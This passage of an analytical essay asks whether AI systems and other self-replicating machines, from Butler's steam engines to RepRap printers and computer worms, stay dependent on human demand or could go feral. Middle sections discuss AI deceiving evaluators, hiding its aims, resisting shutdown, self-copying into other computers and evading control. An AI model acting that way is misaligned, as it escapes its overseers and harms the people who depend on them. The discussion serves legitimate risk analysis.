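The arrangement also depends on who owns the computers. Programs can sell services to one another, but someone has to supply the money they spend on processing, and Miller and Drexler expected that money to come ultimately from people. If the two useless rules also owned the processors, the charges would come back to them, and they could keep rating each other highly for much longer, though they would still need electricity and replacement parts. Conserving money prevents programs from surviving on high ratings alone, but it doesn't guarantee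 that the final customer is a person.

### Breeding AI systems

Almost all AI development now happens in ordinary markets, where companies decide what to copy. Hendrycks counts this as natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but think his conclusion about selfishness depends on a narrower meaning of natural selection, in which nobody chooses what gets copied.

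A wild animal that protects itself and gathers resources will have more offspring in almost any surroundings, so nature is full of self-interested animals. In a kennel, how many offspring a dog has depends on what the breeder likes. Boudry and Friederich therefore expect selection by people to favour selfishness only when people want it or fail to notice it.

People use foresight both to choose which changes to try and to decide which results to keep. Aircraft engineers, for example, understand enough physics to predict which changes are worth trying, so their variations are better than random ones. Boudry and Friederich consider deciding what to keep more important, since a breeder can get calmer dogs from random mutations just by choosing the calm puppies. They point out that GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to develop a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 made altered copies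 of itself and competed with other models in the wild.

Drexler has since made a related point, which Boudry quotes with approval in *What Does AI Want?*. Selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. Training keeps the settings that produce better answers, and it normally does not reward a model for protecting itself.

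Dogs may even be a pessimistic comparison for AI systems. In a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, which still kick when distressed. AI systems have no wild ancestors from which to inherit this instinct, but they do learn from enormous amounts of text written by people, who have it.

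### Whether competition spoils the breeding

Breeders can also want the wrong things. A company may release a product that its own engineers consider unsafe because it expects a rival to release one first. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers who care about arriving alive, so they investigate accidents and advertise their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition between operators would weaken safety standards, but the standards rose over the decades.

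Neither industry became safer through customers' choices alone. Boudry and Friederich say that competition tends towards safety if buyers care about it, regulators insist on it, or the law makes companies pay for accidents. An air crash is also hard to hide, and passengers usually know whose plane it was.

Boudry and Friederich consider two ways AI may differ from technologies such as reactors and aeroplanes. Regulators can work through the known ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody has such a list for a technology that people use for nearly everything. Engineers also understand aeroplanes much better than they understand the insides of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, but their ignorance did not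 make the crops selfish.

A lack of understanding does not by itself seem to favour any particular trait, but it makes some bad traits harder to select against. A poisonous potato makes people ill fairly soon, whereas an AI system may behave well in every test and badly in a situation that nobody thought to test. Müller and colleagues made this objection in their published reply to Boudry, writing that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk".

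### Useful, pleasing and deceptive

"Selected for usefulness" can also mean more than one thing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) explains that people select technologies for how well they achieve their users' goals, "or more generally" for how well they satisfy their users' preferences. Satisfying preferences is a much broader criterion, and a technology can meet it while doing its user terrible harm. Heylighen worries about sycophantic chatbots, which agree with whatever a user believes, and cites reports that some have encouraged psychosis or suicide.

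Boudry makes a similar point about cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. Müller and colleagues ask him who was really in control when people bred cannabis plants for a stronger drug. He replies that people were, since the plants became stronger because growers and customers wanted them to. That is a reasonable answer about control, but it means domestication does not guarantee that a product benefits anyone.

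The view is most plausible if "useful" means that somebody wants the thing enough to have it copied, for good reasons or bad, whether or not it benefits them. A cigarette brand, for example, lasts while people buy it, even though smoking harms them, and disappears when they stop.

Deception is a harder case because the buyer may not want the system after learning its real properties. The usual worry is that an intelligent AI system will work out how people are judging it and hide its true aims. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because the system must already have selfish aims to hide them, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian version of the worry would require many generations of systems, each a little more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively.

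The reply works against a story about scheming machines, but less well against the simpler possibility that some systems happen to look better than they are. As Boudry says, a moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone. A misleading product can likewise sell without any secret aim. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AI systems that design their own successors, in which real usefulness and deception will both evolve if both add to a system's fitness.

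Boudry argues that deception currently lowers an AI system's fitness, since companies retrain models that appear to deceive people. But companies can only retrain against deception they detect, so the same pressure may favour deception they miss. The mathematical paper suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. This would make it harder to succeed by charming the judges, although exact measures create problems of their own. Heylighen gives the example of schools, where teachers who concentrate on an exam can raise scores without improving understanding.

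A machine sold through deception still depends on demand, because customers stop buying it once they find out. Deception would matter more for persistence if it hid an ability to spread without customers, because by the time they found out, refusing to buy the machine would not stop the copying.

### When people stop choosing

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if human selection ended, and AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for survival over many generations, they would probably evolve to protect themselves and seek power. They might also resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich take an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off a huge jungle, filling it with millions of robots, and letting the winners use the factory inside to make more of their own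 kind.

Heylighen draws the same boundary. He describes living things as systems that produce and maintain themselves, whereas present AI systems produce answers for somebody else and depend on data centre staff to restore the electricity if it fails. But he writes that an AI system could become dangerous if it acquired a kind of fitness "independent of its usefulness to humans". Systems that needed electricity to make more copies of themselves might compete with people for it. If the copies also varied, selection would favour the ones that spread fastest, whether or not they were useful. He therefore thinks that giving AI agents the power to replicate is probably a bad idea.

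The people who make the best case for selection by usefulness think it holds only while people control the copying, and Boudry doubts that people always will. He considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or deliberate release, and that people would find it very hard to eliminate them all. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to eliminate them would favour the systems best at avoiding it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

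He does not expect this to end the world. Computer viruses and the programs that detect them have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. His forecast is about how much damage the feral systems would do, but a long contest that neither side wins also means that the unwanted replicators persist.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that feral systems, if sufficiently intelligent, might plan their own development rather than evolve by blind selection, choosing which features to keep much as engineers do now. Those choices would no longer reflect human preferences. Whether the resulting systems were selfish would depend on the preferences they already had when they took over their own development.

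A machine outside human control becomes feral only if it can replace its losses when people stop doing so, with the materials it can get and despite the defences it meets. Discarded toasters, for example, are under nobody's control but do not multiply. Most machines are far from having this ability. Software that already copies itself may have it from the start, which is why Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues go further, recommending "absolute and complete" centralised human control over all reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. This would be much harder to achieve, since anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it.

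## The view that usefulness comes first and independence may follow

A machine might need customers at first but not later. While people want it, they pay for improvements, and some of those could help it keep going without customers. Samuel Butler made this argument in 1863 and again, much more gloomily, in 1872.

### Butler's two versions

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler wrote that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. One of his examples was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes, the knob was a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl from marking the table. It shrank after smokers stopped resting their pipes on it, like an organ that an animal no longer needs. Butler thought machines had fewer of these leftovers than animals because human selection works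 faster.

He expected machines to overtake people eventually, and at first he wrote about this cheerfully. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since turned this conjecture into a mathematical model. But a machine's need for people wouldn't guarantee kindness. People need hens for their eggs and keep many of them in cages. Any protection also lasts only as long as the need does. Farmers kept millions of working horses until tractors did the work more cheaply, and then they kept far fewer.

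Butler was inconsistent about how long machines would need people. He wrote that the delivery of young machines would "remain always in our hands", and a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs. He thought people would help, since they would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". His evidence was that machines already helped to make other machines, and that more people every day spent their lives tending them. He ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove people were already slaves.

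People can depend heavily on a machine without the machine becoming any less dependent on them. Most people would starve without ploughs, but ploughs still rust if nobody uses them.

Butler expanded the letter in 1865 and later drew on it for *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has banned most machinery. An Erewhonian professor argues for the ban in a treatise called the "Book of the Machines". He writes that animals improve by struggling with one another, but machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. A manufacturer with poor machines loses business to one with better machines, and the better machines multiply. He thinks machines gain power by serving people, because each service makes people more willing to build and tend more of them. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin describe these machines as parasites that benefit from people's unwitting help.

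The hopeful argument from the letter also appears in the novel, but the professor attributes it to other people and rejects it. He is horrified by the idea that anything could surpass the human race, even if it behaved kindly afterwards.

Butler also changed his claim about reproduction. In the letter, machines have not yet developed reproductive organs. The professor thinks they already have a reproductive system that includes people. He points out that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, and nobody concludes that it cannot reproduce.

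Butler's comparison with red clover is a good one, but clover still depends on bees. In New Zealand, it produced very little seed until settlers brought in English bumblebees in 1885. Clover also has to give bees nectar in return for pollination. It is therefore a lineage (a replicator together with its descendants) that has lasted for millions of years by providing a service, without becoming independent.

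### Paying for independence

Butler assumed that people would want machines to reproduce, but did not really explain why they would pay for it. J. Doyne Farmer, then a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin gave some reasons in *Artificial Life* (1990). They predicted that a new class of organisms, originally designed by people, would probably appear within 50 to 100 years.

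In their account, the first of these organisms are simple tools. People alter a tool's "genome", its blueprint or program, to make a better product, much as carmakers amend the drawings for next year's model. Farmer and Belin describe this as a symbiosis in which one species redesigns another for the benefit of both. The tools would no longer depend on people once they could rewrite their own genomes. They could then improve much faster than animals, because they would not have to wait for lucky mutations. Farmer and Belin imagine a giraffe that realises a longer neck would be useful and engineers one for its offspring.

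Their best example of why people would want such a tool is a NASA-sponsored study of aluminium mines on the moon. The mining machines would use some of the metal to make copies of themselves, and the study concluded that 100 metric tons of material from Earth would be enough to start. Drexler's argument that customers would rather have factories without self-replication is much weaker on the moon. Buying parts on Earth is usually cheaper than building a machine that makes all its own, but every part bought for a lunar mine has to arrive by rocket, so customers would pay for a machine that needs fewer of them.

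Owners would probably not pay for complete independence. If a machine makes 90 per cent of its own parts, the owner has to ship a tenth of each new copy. At 99 per cent, the owner ships only a hundredth. That last hundredth would probably be parts like computer chips, which are light to ship and very hard to make. An owner who stopped at 99 per cent would get nearly all the savings and could still halt the copying by withholding the chips.

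An army might choose differently, because it wants weapons that keep working after an enemy cuts the supply lines. Farmer and Belin were especially worried about this. They retell the plot of Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which defence satellites start to reproduce because their makers have difficulty sending material into space. The satellites evolve into hostile organisms that the planet below can't control. Farmer and Belin warn that people might agree to dismantle self-reproducing weapons and find that they no longer could.

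Most of their evidence concerned how close the technology was. They cited a factory that made Macintosh computers with almost no human workers, and the 1988 worm that stopped computers at many American universities and laboratories. They also estimated that the human brain has ten billion neurons, each handling 100 bits a second, for a total of a trillion bits a second. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, so they forecast that computers would match the brain by about 2025. Even if their estimate for the brain was a thousand times too low, the date would be only 20 years later.

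Farmer and Belin expected software to take longer, since it would require programs that could write other programs and pursue goals in unfamiliar situations. Programs now do both. Farmer and Belin were therefore roughly right about the technology, but these programs have not become independent, because they run in data centres that people build, power and repair.

### Growing together

The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that the dependence may become mutual instead of ending. They use "evolutionary individual" for something that reproduces and evolves as a unit. A dog is one, although it consists of trillions of cells. Individuals have sometimes merged into larger ones. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, come from a partnership between two microbes, and mitochondria are what remains of one of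 them.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) says that in the human version, people would reproduce and supply energy while AI served as the information hub. As early signs, it lists AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, the way people and AI systems train each other, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs that people are coming to depend on AI, as Butler said they were coming to depend on steam engines, but they don't show that people and AI are starting to reproduce as a unit.

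Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed a way this could happen. Parents would copy the algorithms on their own AI devices to their children's devices. If AI spread only this way, versions that helped families have more children would leave more copies, so selection would favour AI that was good for families, or at least made them larger. But companies now supply the same model to millions of customers, and the number of copies barely depends on how many children those customers have.

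In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that current AI is not yet independent. Large language models broadly fit his category of systems that last and change through retraining but don't reproduce independently. Such systems could affect how people evolve, but they and their users would not form a new individual. He adds that tools and language have also changed human evolution while still depending on people to keep them in use.

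Rainey gives contagious cancers as an example of something that began as part of another organism and broke away. A few cancers can spread from one animal to another, including one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and several in shellfish. The dog cancer, which usually spreads during mating, descends from a cell in one dog's body, and its lineage has outlived that dog by thousands of years. These cells have lost their functional niche but still have an ecological one.

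Ordinary cancers also escape the body's control over cell reproduction, but nearly all of them die with the patient because they cannot get into another body. A machine that escaped its owners would have the same problem if it could not find new resources. Even the dog cancer is independent only of the body it came from, since it still needs other dogs.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think AI may become independent. In their view, this would happen when AI systems moved from "breeder" conditions, where people control which systems reproduce, to an open "ecosystem" where nobody does.

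One reason they expect this is that AI companies, unlike farmers, are selecting for a trait that may help their product escape. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that a more intelligent AI system will be better at deceiving people and getting round their controls. It need not be more intelligent than people to do harm, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the mammals it infects.

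The other reason, which Boudry accepts, is that imperfect control favours the systems best at evading it. This argument holds only if the ability to escape is heritable. If one copy gets out because an engineer left a password on a public website, its descendants will be no better at finding passwords.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes the transition to an ecosystem possible. The experiments show that *s*, the rate at which a system copies itself, can be above zero. To last without users, the system would also need *s* to be at least as high as *d*, the rate at which copies disappear, while running on computers whose owners would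 want to delete it.

Müller and colleagues think regulators should act before that evidence exists. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, since even Boudry and Friederich consider feral AI a grave danger, but it is not evidence that feral AI is likely.

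Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a more practical criticism. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but want measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI system can evolve enough to need controls. This seems right, because many cases will fall between the two. For example, a company might approve every new version of an agent while the agent decides how many copies to run.

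### Pigs and maize

Some domesticated animals and plants have gone on to live without people, while others have come to depend on them. Escaped and released pigs have formed large wild populations in the United States and Australia. Dingoes descend from dogs that came to Australia with people thousands of years ago and have lived wild for most of the time since. Maize can barely reproduce without people because its husk holds the kernels on the cob, and if a whole cob falls, the seedlings come up so close together that few survive. Domestic silk moths can't fly, and the bananas in most supermarkets have no working seeds.

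What people wanted from pigs and maize explains the difference better than how long people have kept them, which is roughly 9,000 years for both. For most of that time, farmers let their pigs find much of their own food and raise their own young, so the pigs stayed good at both. Maize growers could harvest only the kernels that stayed on the plant. Every harvest therefore favoured plants that were worse at scattering their seeds.

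Microbes that live inside other organisms can become as dependent as maize. *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* describes microbes living inside fungi that range from loose associates to partners that have lost part of their genome and rely on the fungus's metabolism. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* reports that organisms that come to depend on one another for essential functions typically lose the ability to live apart. Mitochondria have been useful to their hosts for more than a billion years. Rainey notes that they still have their own genome and can replicate, but are "in essence, subservient" to the cell.

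The same thing could happen to machines. Suppose a tool starts with *s* = 0.06 and *d* = 0.1, and that *u*, the copying its users pay for, is 0.2. Its makers improve it six times, raising *u* by 0.05 each time. If each improvement also happens to raise *s* by 0.01, the tool ends up with *s* = 0.12 and its numbers grow by 52 per cent a period. If each one lowers *s* by 0.01 instead, *s* falls to zero and the numbers grow by 40 per cent. If the users then leave, the first version still grows by 2 per cent a period, while the second shrinks by 10 per cent. Strong sales are therefore a poor guide to whether a machine is becoming more independent of its users.

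AI systems may be moving towards independence in some ways and away from it in others. Customers want agents that can recover from errors and work for days without supervision, and those abilities would also help an agent survive alone. But customers also want the most capable models, which tend to be very large and to need specialised chips, so a runaway copy would have far fewer computers to run on.

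## Would anyone build or keep up a replicator that does nothing else?

Engineers have been designing self-replicating machines since the 1950s, and the major designs have generally been meant to yield a product. In "Artificial Living Plants" (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed machines, still unbuilt, that would stand on the seashore or, in later versions, float on the open sea, and use solar energy to build copies of themselves from air, water and minerals. Their owners would then harvest them for materials.

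The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse got a little further. He was mainly interested in manufacturing goods, and he began building an assembly machine, the SRS72, as a first step towards a workshop that could copy itself. He abandoned it in 1974 for unknown reasons, apparently before it worked, according to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history.

The NASA study of lunar mining that Farmer and Belin cited dates from 1980. Richard Laing, who had worked on the theory of self-reproducing machines, led the team. One of its ideas was a factory that would grow on the moon. The team concentrated on replicators that would also manufacture other goods. NASA did not pursue the project.

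Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on a more recent version. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* describes a machine that would use local materials to build infrastructure on the moon cheaply. Each machine would make two more in every generation, so one would lead to about two million after 13 generations. When they wrote the paper, Ellery's group had nearly finished a 3D-printed electric motor but had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube. The machine would use vacuum tubes for computing because the moon has the materials to make them.

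Much of their paper is about how to stop the machines. The moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would need salt from Earth to make magnets, silicone plastics and clear glass. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply near the lunar south pole. The sponsors could end the copying by withholding either supply if they lost interest, so all the copying would count as *u* in the notation used earlier. Ellery and Eiben also considered making every machine in one central factory, which would give people more control, but thought this would lose most of the advantage of self-replication.

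These designs fit the claim that nobody would build a replicator that does nothing else, but they are weak evidence for it. Nobody has built the useful versions either, so the lack of useless ones may only show that any self-replicating machine would be difficult and expensive to build. Engineers also need sponsors. One who mainly wants to watch a machine copy itself still has to tell NASA what it would get for its money, so the promised product is better evidence of what sponsors want than of why the engineer wants to build the machine.

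### A printer that prints printer parts

The best real case is RepRap (short for "replicating rapid prototyper"), a 3D printer that can make many of its own plastic parts. The engineer Adrian Bowyer began the project at the University of Bath in 2005. He said his reason was "curiosity" in an interview for HackSpace magazine, *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer*. Self-replicating machines had interested him since childhood, and when his university bought some commercial 3D printers, he wondered whether one could be versatile enough to copy itself.

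Bowyer's curiosity was enough to start the project, but the printers would spread only if other people wanted to build them. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), which Bowyer co-wrote, explains how he hoped to make that happen. Researchers had often tried to make artificial replicators as self-sufficient as possible, but Bowyer noticed that evolution had rarely produced self-sufficient organisms. Apart from a few microbes that can live alone in rock, nearly all species depend on others to survive and breed.

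He therefore looked for a species that his machine could depend on, and chose people. Machines can make accurate parts over and over, but they are bad at assembly tasks that a small child finds easy. The printer would make a kit of parts, and people would assemble it. People would benefit in return, because a printer versatile enough to make its own parts could probably make other things that its owner wanted.

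The paper quotes Butler's passage about the red clover. Bowyer modelled the relationship between people and printers on the partnership between insects and flowers, with people as the insects and printed goods as the nectar. That partnership has lasted about 140 million years, and Bowyer hoped the one between people and printers would be similarly stable, with neither able to do better by changing its behaviour alone.

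The comparison also gave Bowyer a reason to give the designs away, since a flower would leave fewer descendants if its genes could be copied only for a fee. RepRap's licence let anyone copy the machine for free, as long as they published any improvements on similar terms. He expected the printers to evolve as Labradors did from wolves, through people choosing which changes to keep.

RepRap made 48 per cent of its own parts by number, or 13 per cent counting nuts, bolts and washers. Builders bought the rest, including motors, electronics and steel rods. The first copy performed as well as the original. It started work at Bath on 29 May 2008, when it printed a belt tensioner for itself in about 20 minutes.

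There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008, all with plastic parts from commercial machines. By 2010, Jones and colleagues conservatively estimated that there were 4,500 RepRaps and related printers worldwide, a doubling about every three months. One Canadian owner, Wade Bortz, printed a complete set of parts and sold it to two other builders for a case of beer.

The growth doesn't show that printers were mostly making printers. The total of 4,500 includes "RepStraps", which could make parts for a RepRap but not a significant share of their own. Companies were already selling RepStraps, and Jones and colleagues could not tell how many were in the total.

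### What buyers wanted

Bowyer worked out how quickly self-copying could overtake mass production. A moulding machine that makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour makes 240,000 a day. Suppose a RepRap makes one comb and one copy of itself each day. After 18 days there would be 262,144 RepRaps, which would make more combs a day than the moulding machine, "assuming people give them house-room".

Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) points out that people also have to maintain the printers. It reported that almost nobody was replicating them ten years into the project. Owners were busy keeping their machines working and printing the things they had wanted a printer for. When they did print printer parts, it was often to improve their current machine or build a better one.

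A set of printed parts for a popular RepRap design cost around $120 in about 2012, $40 to $60 two years later, and as little as $10 to $20 by 2016, when sets were arriving from countries with lower wages. Someone who spent three hours printing and selling a $15 set would earn less than $5 an hour after paying for the plastic. Owners also saved little by printing their own parts. A complete RepRap cost about $500 to build, so all the plastic parts together made up only 2 to 4 per cent of a copy's value.

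Hackaday's article cites no survey, and some of its readers disagreed. One had used their machine mostly to print parts for printers, about a dozen in all. But this reader also wrote that prices had fallen so far that building more printers no longer made economic sense.

Competition from factories also hurt the people who sold RepRaps. Bowyer's company stopped trading in January 2016. *RepRapPro Ltd. to Close Doors & Cease Trading as of January 15th* quotes its explanation that the market for low-cost printers had become too crowded for a small specialist company to expand.

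A few large manufacturers now dominate that market. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, four of them shipped 88 per cent of printers costing less than $2,500. China exported 2.46 million 3D printers between January and April, according to *China Exported 2.46 Million 3D Printers in Four Months*. At that rate, China exports as many printers every five or six hours as Jones and colleagues thought existed in 2010.

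Changes in RepRap's design give some idea of what builders valued, although market shares don't show why people chose these printers. Between the first version, Darwin, and the second, Mendel, the cost of materials fell from €500 to €350, the weight halved to 7 kilograms, and the printing volume nearly doubled. The share of parts that the printer could make stayed at 48 per cent.

Some users raised that share to 57 per cent by fitting simpler bearings, but most later designers lowered it. Early RepRaps had frames of threaded rod, which kept down the number of special parts but made the printers hard to calibrate. Designers replaced the rods with large pieces cut from metal or plastic, or with aluminium beams, and in a few designs they gave up on self-copying. Customers also paid $1,200 to $2,500 for printers that could not copy themselves but worked with little adjustment.

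Buyers mostly seem to have wanted good printing and little trouble. Self-copying was valuable while it provided a cheap way to get a printer. In 2010 the cheapest proprietary rival cost about $9,900, so friends who could print parts for one another saved a lot of money. The ability stopped mattering once factories could supply printers for less, and designers gave it up when it conflicted with other goals. Some enthusiasts valued self-copying for its own sake, but too few to keep it common.

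RepRap's designs lasted much better than its self-copying. In an interview with the printer manufacturer Prusa, Bowyer said that there are now hundreds of designs and that many commercial printers build on the project's work. He had expected RepRap either to spread exponentially or to die out from technical problems or lack of interest, and had given it even odds. RepRap spread as drawings and software, which people copy because they want the printers. A RepRap design persists much as a toaster design does, although engineers could begin with a machine that printed some of its own parts.

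### Replicators with no other job

Some researchers have built physical replicators that make only copies of themselves. Jones and colleagues describe Lionel and Roger Penrose's wooden blocks, which hook together into copies when someone shakes the surface under them. In 2003 another team built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from ready-made sections in 135 seconds. In 2005 a third team made stacks of swivelling cubes that could build more stacks if someone supplied the cubes.

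Freitas and Merkle explain that an interest in biology originally drove research on self-replicating machines, and that much of it aims to understand how self-replication works. The work has been cheap enough to do without promising a product. But each of these machines needs someone to supply special parts, so it stops copying itself when the researchers have finished with it.

Writing a replicating program can take even less work, and people have done it for very different reasons. In *Viruses Are Good for You*, Dibbell (1995) interviewed a young New Yorker who called himself Hellraiser and described viruses as "the electronic form of graffiti". He had painted his tag on trains and trucks as a teenager. In 1990 a virus called Jerusalem infected his computer, and he realised that a virus could carry his name around the world. He studied Jerusalem for weeks, replaced a few characters of its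 code with his own tag, and infected as many computers as he could.

Other virus writers seem to have wanted to play a joke or get attention. Every 5 January, the Joshi virus made people type "Happy Birthday Joshi" before they could use their computers. Dibbell wrote that most viruses in circulation carried no deliberately harmful instructions.

Mark Ludwig, who had a doctorate in physics, studied computer viruses because they behaved like living things. He offered $25 for every virus sent to him and held a contest for the smallest working one. He also wrote a program that let viruses pass on random changes to their descendants, so that versions that escaped detection could become more common. He published its source code in a book.

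The ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, the simulation of competing programs, because he wanted to watch evolution happen instead of studying its results. He worried that his programs might escape, so he designed them to run only on a simulated computer. He later hoped that evolution would produce useful software, but he had started the project without needing it to be useful.

These people show that some would build a useless replicator, since anyone who can write one can act alone. Suppose that only one programmer in 100,000 would enjoy releasing one. Among ten million programmers, that is still 100 people, and the others' disapproval would not stop them. A lunar factory is different because a large organisation would have to agree to pay for it.

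A replicator can also outlast its author's interest in it. Hellraiser eventually gave up writing viruses because he decided it was wrong to fill other people's computers with garbage, but this didn't affect the copies already in circulation.

### If every motive counts as a use

Someone could reply that all these replicators were useful. Hellraiser got attention, Ludwig and Ray got experiments, and even a joke virus amused its author. The broad definition of "functional niche" adopted earlier seems to support this, because it counts an experimenter's interest as a use.

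But people rarely build anything without some motive. If every motive counts as a use, then by definition nobody deliberately builds a replicator without a use. That claim would remain true however many pointless viruses people wrote, so it can't help anyone predict whether someone will write another. It also leaves out replicators that nobody meant to make. Ray started Tierra with an 80-byte program, and copying errors produced 45-byte programs that he hadn't designed, which reproduced by using their neighbours' code.

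The broad meaning of "use" still helps when asking whether a replicator will last, because curiosity and fame can run out. But a claim about what people will build needs a narrower meaning that excludes the pleasure of making something that copies itself and the attention it brings.

Specifying how much people are willing to spend also makes the claim easier to test. One testable version is that people will not pay for a self-replicating system that costs more than an ordinary research project, or keep paying for more copies of it, unless the copies do something besides replicate. A billion-dollar lunar factory that made only more factories would refute the first part, and a large group of owners who kept paying for such copies for decades would refute the second.

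People are unlikely to pay for long to copy a machine that has no other use, and RepRap gives this some support. Its early builders were probably more enthusiastic about self-replication than ordinary customers would be, and the printers also made useful things. Even so, most owners didn't print copies when they had something better to do with their time.

The first part is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have built an expensive physical replicator that makes no product, but nobody has built the proposed lunar factories, which were meant to make products, either. A single rich enthusiast could also prove it wrong. Jeff Bezos has reportedly put $42 million into a clock designed to run for 10,000 years inside a mountain in Texas, and a self-replicating machine might appeal to the same sort of patron.

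Neither part has much bearing on replicators that take little money or effort to build. Personal computers reduced the work of making a replicating program to a few weeks of one person's time, and people soon wrote programs that did little besides replicate. The same could happen with hardware if general-purpose manufacturing equipment became cheap and capable enough. The cost of upkeep hardly matters for a virus, because the owners of the infected computers, not its author, pay for the copying without having agreed to it.

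## Computer worms that outlive their makers' interest

Abandoned computer worms are the closest thing yet to artificial replicators that serve nobody. A worm's operators may use it to steal data or sell things, but once they leave, nobody wants the remaining copies. In the notation used earlier, *u* is then zero, and the worm lasts only if its own copying, *s*, keeps up with its losses, *d*.

Researchers can count the copies of some worms because infected computers regularly contact a server for instructions. Anyone who takes over the server's address can record which computers contact it, an arrangement security engineers call a sinkhole.

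### The epidemic threshold

In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes their main result, an epidemic threshold above which a virus can spread widely and below which it infects a few machines and dies out.

In some models of computer viruses, a computer is either infected or clean, and a cleaned computer can catch the virus again. An infected computer passes the virus to each computer it exchanges files with at rate β, and owners find and remove it at rate δ. The infection lasts only if β/δ is above a threshold that depends on the network. If every computer exchanges files with *k* others, the threshold is about 1/*k*. It is lower in networks where a few computers have far more connections than the rest.

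Suppose that each computer in a large company swaps floppy disks with ten others, so the threshold is 0.1. An infected computer has a 2 per cent chance each month of infecting any one of those ten, and a 4 per cent chance of being clean by the end of the month. β/δ is then 0.5, five times the threshold. The virus spreads until so many of its contacts are already infected that new infections only just replace the ones that owners remove. At that point the infected share is about

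1 − δ / (*k*β) = 1 − 0.04 / 0.2 = 80 per cent

Even so, roughly one introduction in five would come to nothing, because someone may clean the first few machines before they infect any others.

Now suppose people start sending files by email and swap disks a tenth as often. β falls to 0.002 and β/δ to 0.05, which is half the threshold. The virus will die out, although its code hasn't changed and nobody is trying any harder to remove it. This may take a long time, because once few machines are infected, their number halves only about every three years.

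White and colleagues point out that people on real networks mostly exchange files within small groups, so a virus soon runs out of clean machines nearby and may spread slowly even when well above the threshold. When cleaning a computer includes a repair that prevents reinfection, the virus uses up the vulnerable computers and can last only if new ones keep arriving.

### Viruses that died out

IBM tracked infections in several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, for six years. Programmers had written thousands of PC viruses, but fewer than 10 per cent turned up in the sample. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused two-thirds of the incidents. About a hundred others caused the rest, and most of those appeared only once.

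Several successful viruses later disappeared, or nearly did, when computers changed. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their computers from an infected floppy disk and then used other floppies. Once PCs had hard disks, people rarely started them from floppies. IBM's sample included several cases of Brain between 1988 and 1990 and only one after that. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, started out on 5.25-inch disks and could not spread to the 3.5-inch disks that replaced them.

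Jerusalem, the virus that Hellraiser copied, was among the most common in 1990. IBM recorded five incidents of it in 1994 and one in the first part of 1995. White and colleagues attribute its decline to Microsoft Windows, which often would not start on a computer infected with this type of virus. Windows therefore raised δ in the model, because users had to remove the virus before they could go back to work, whether or not they knew they had one.

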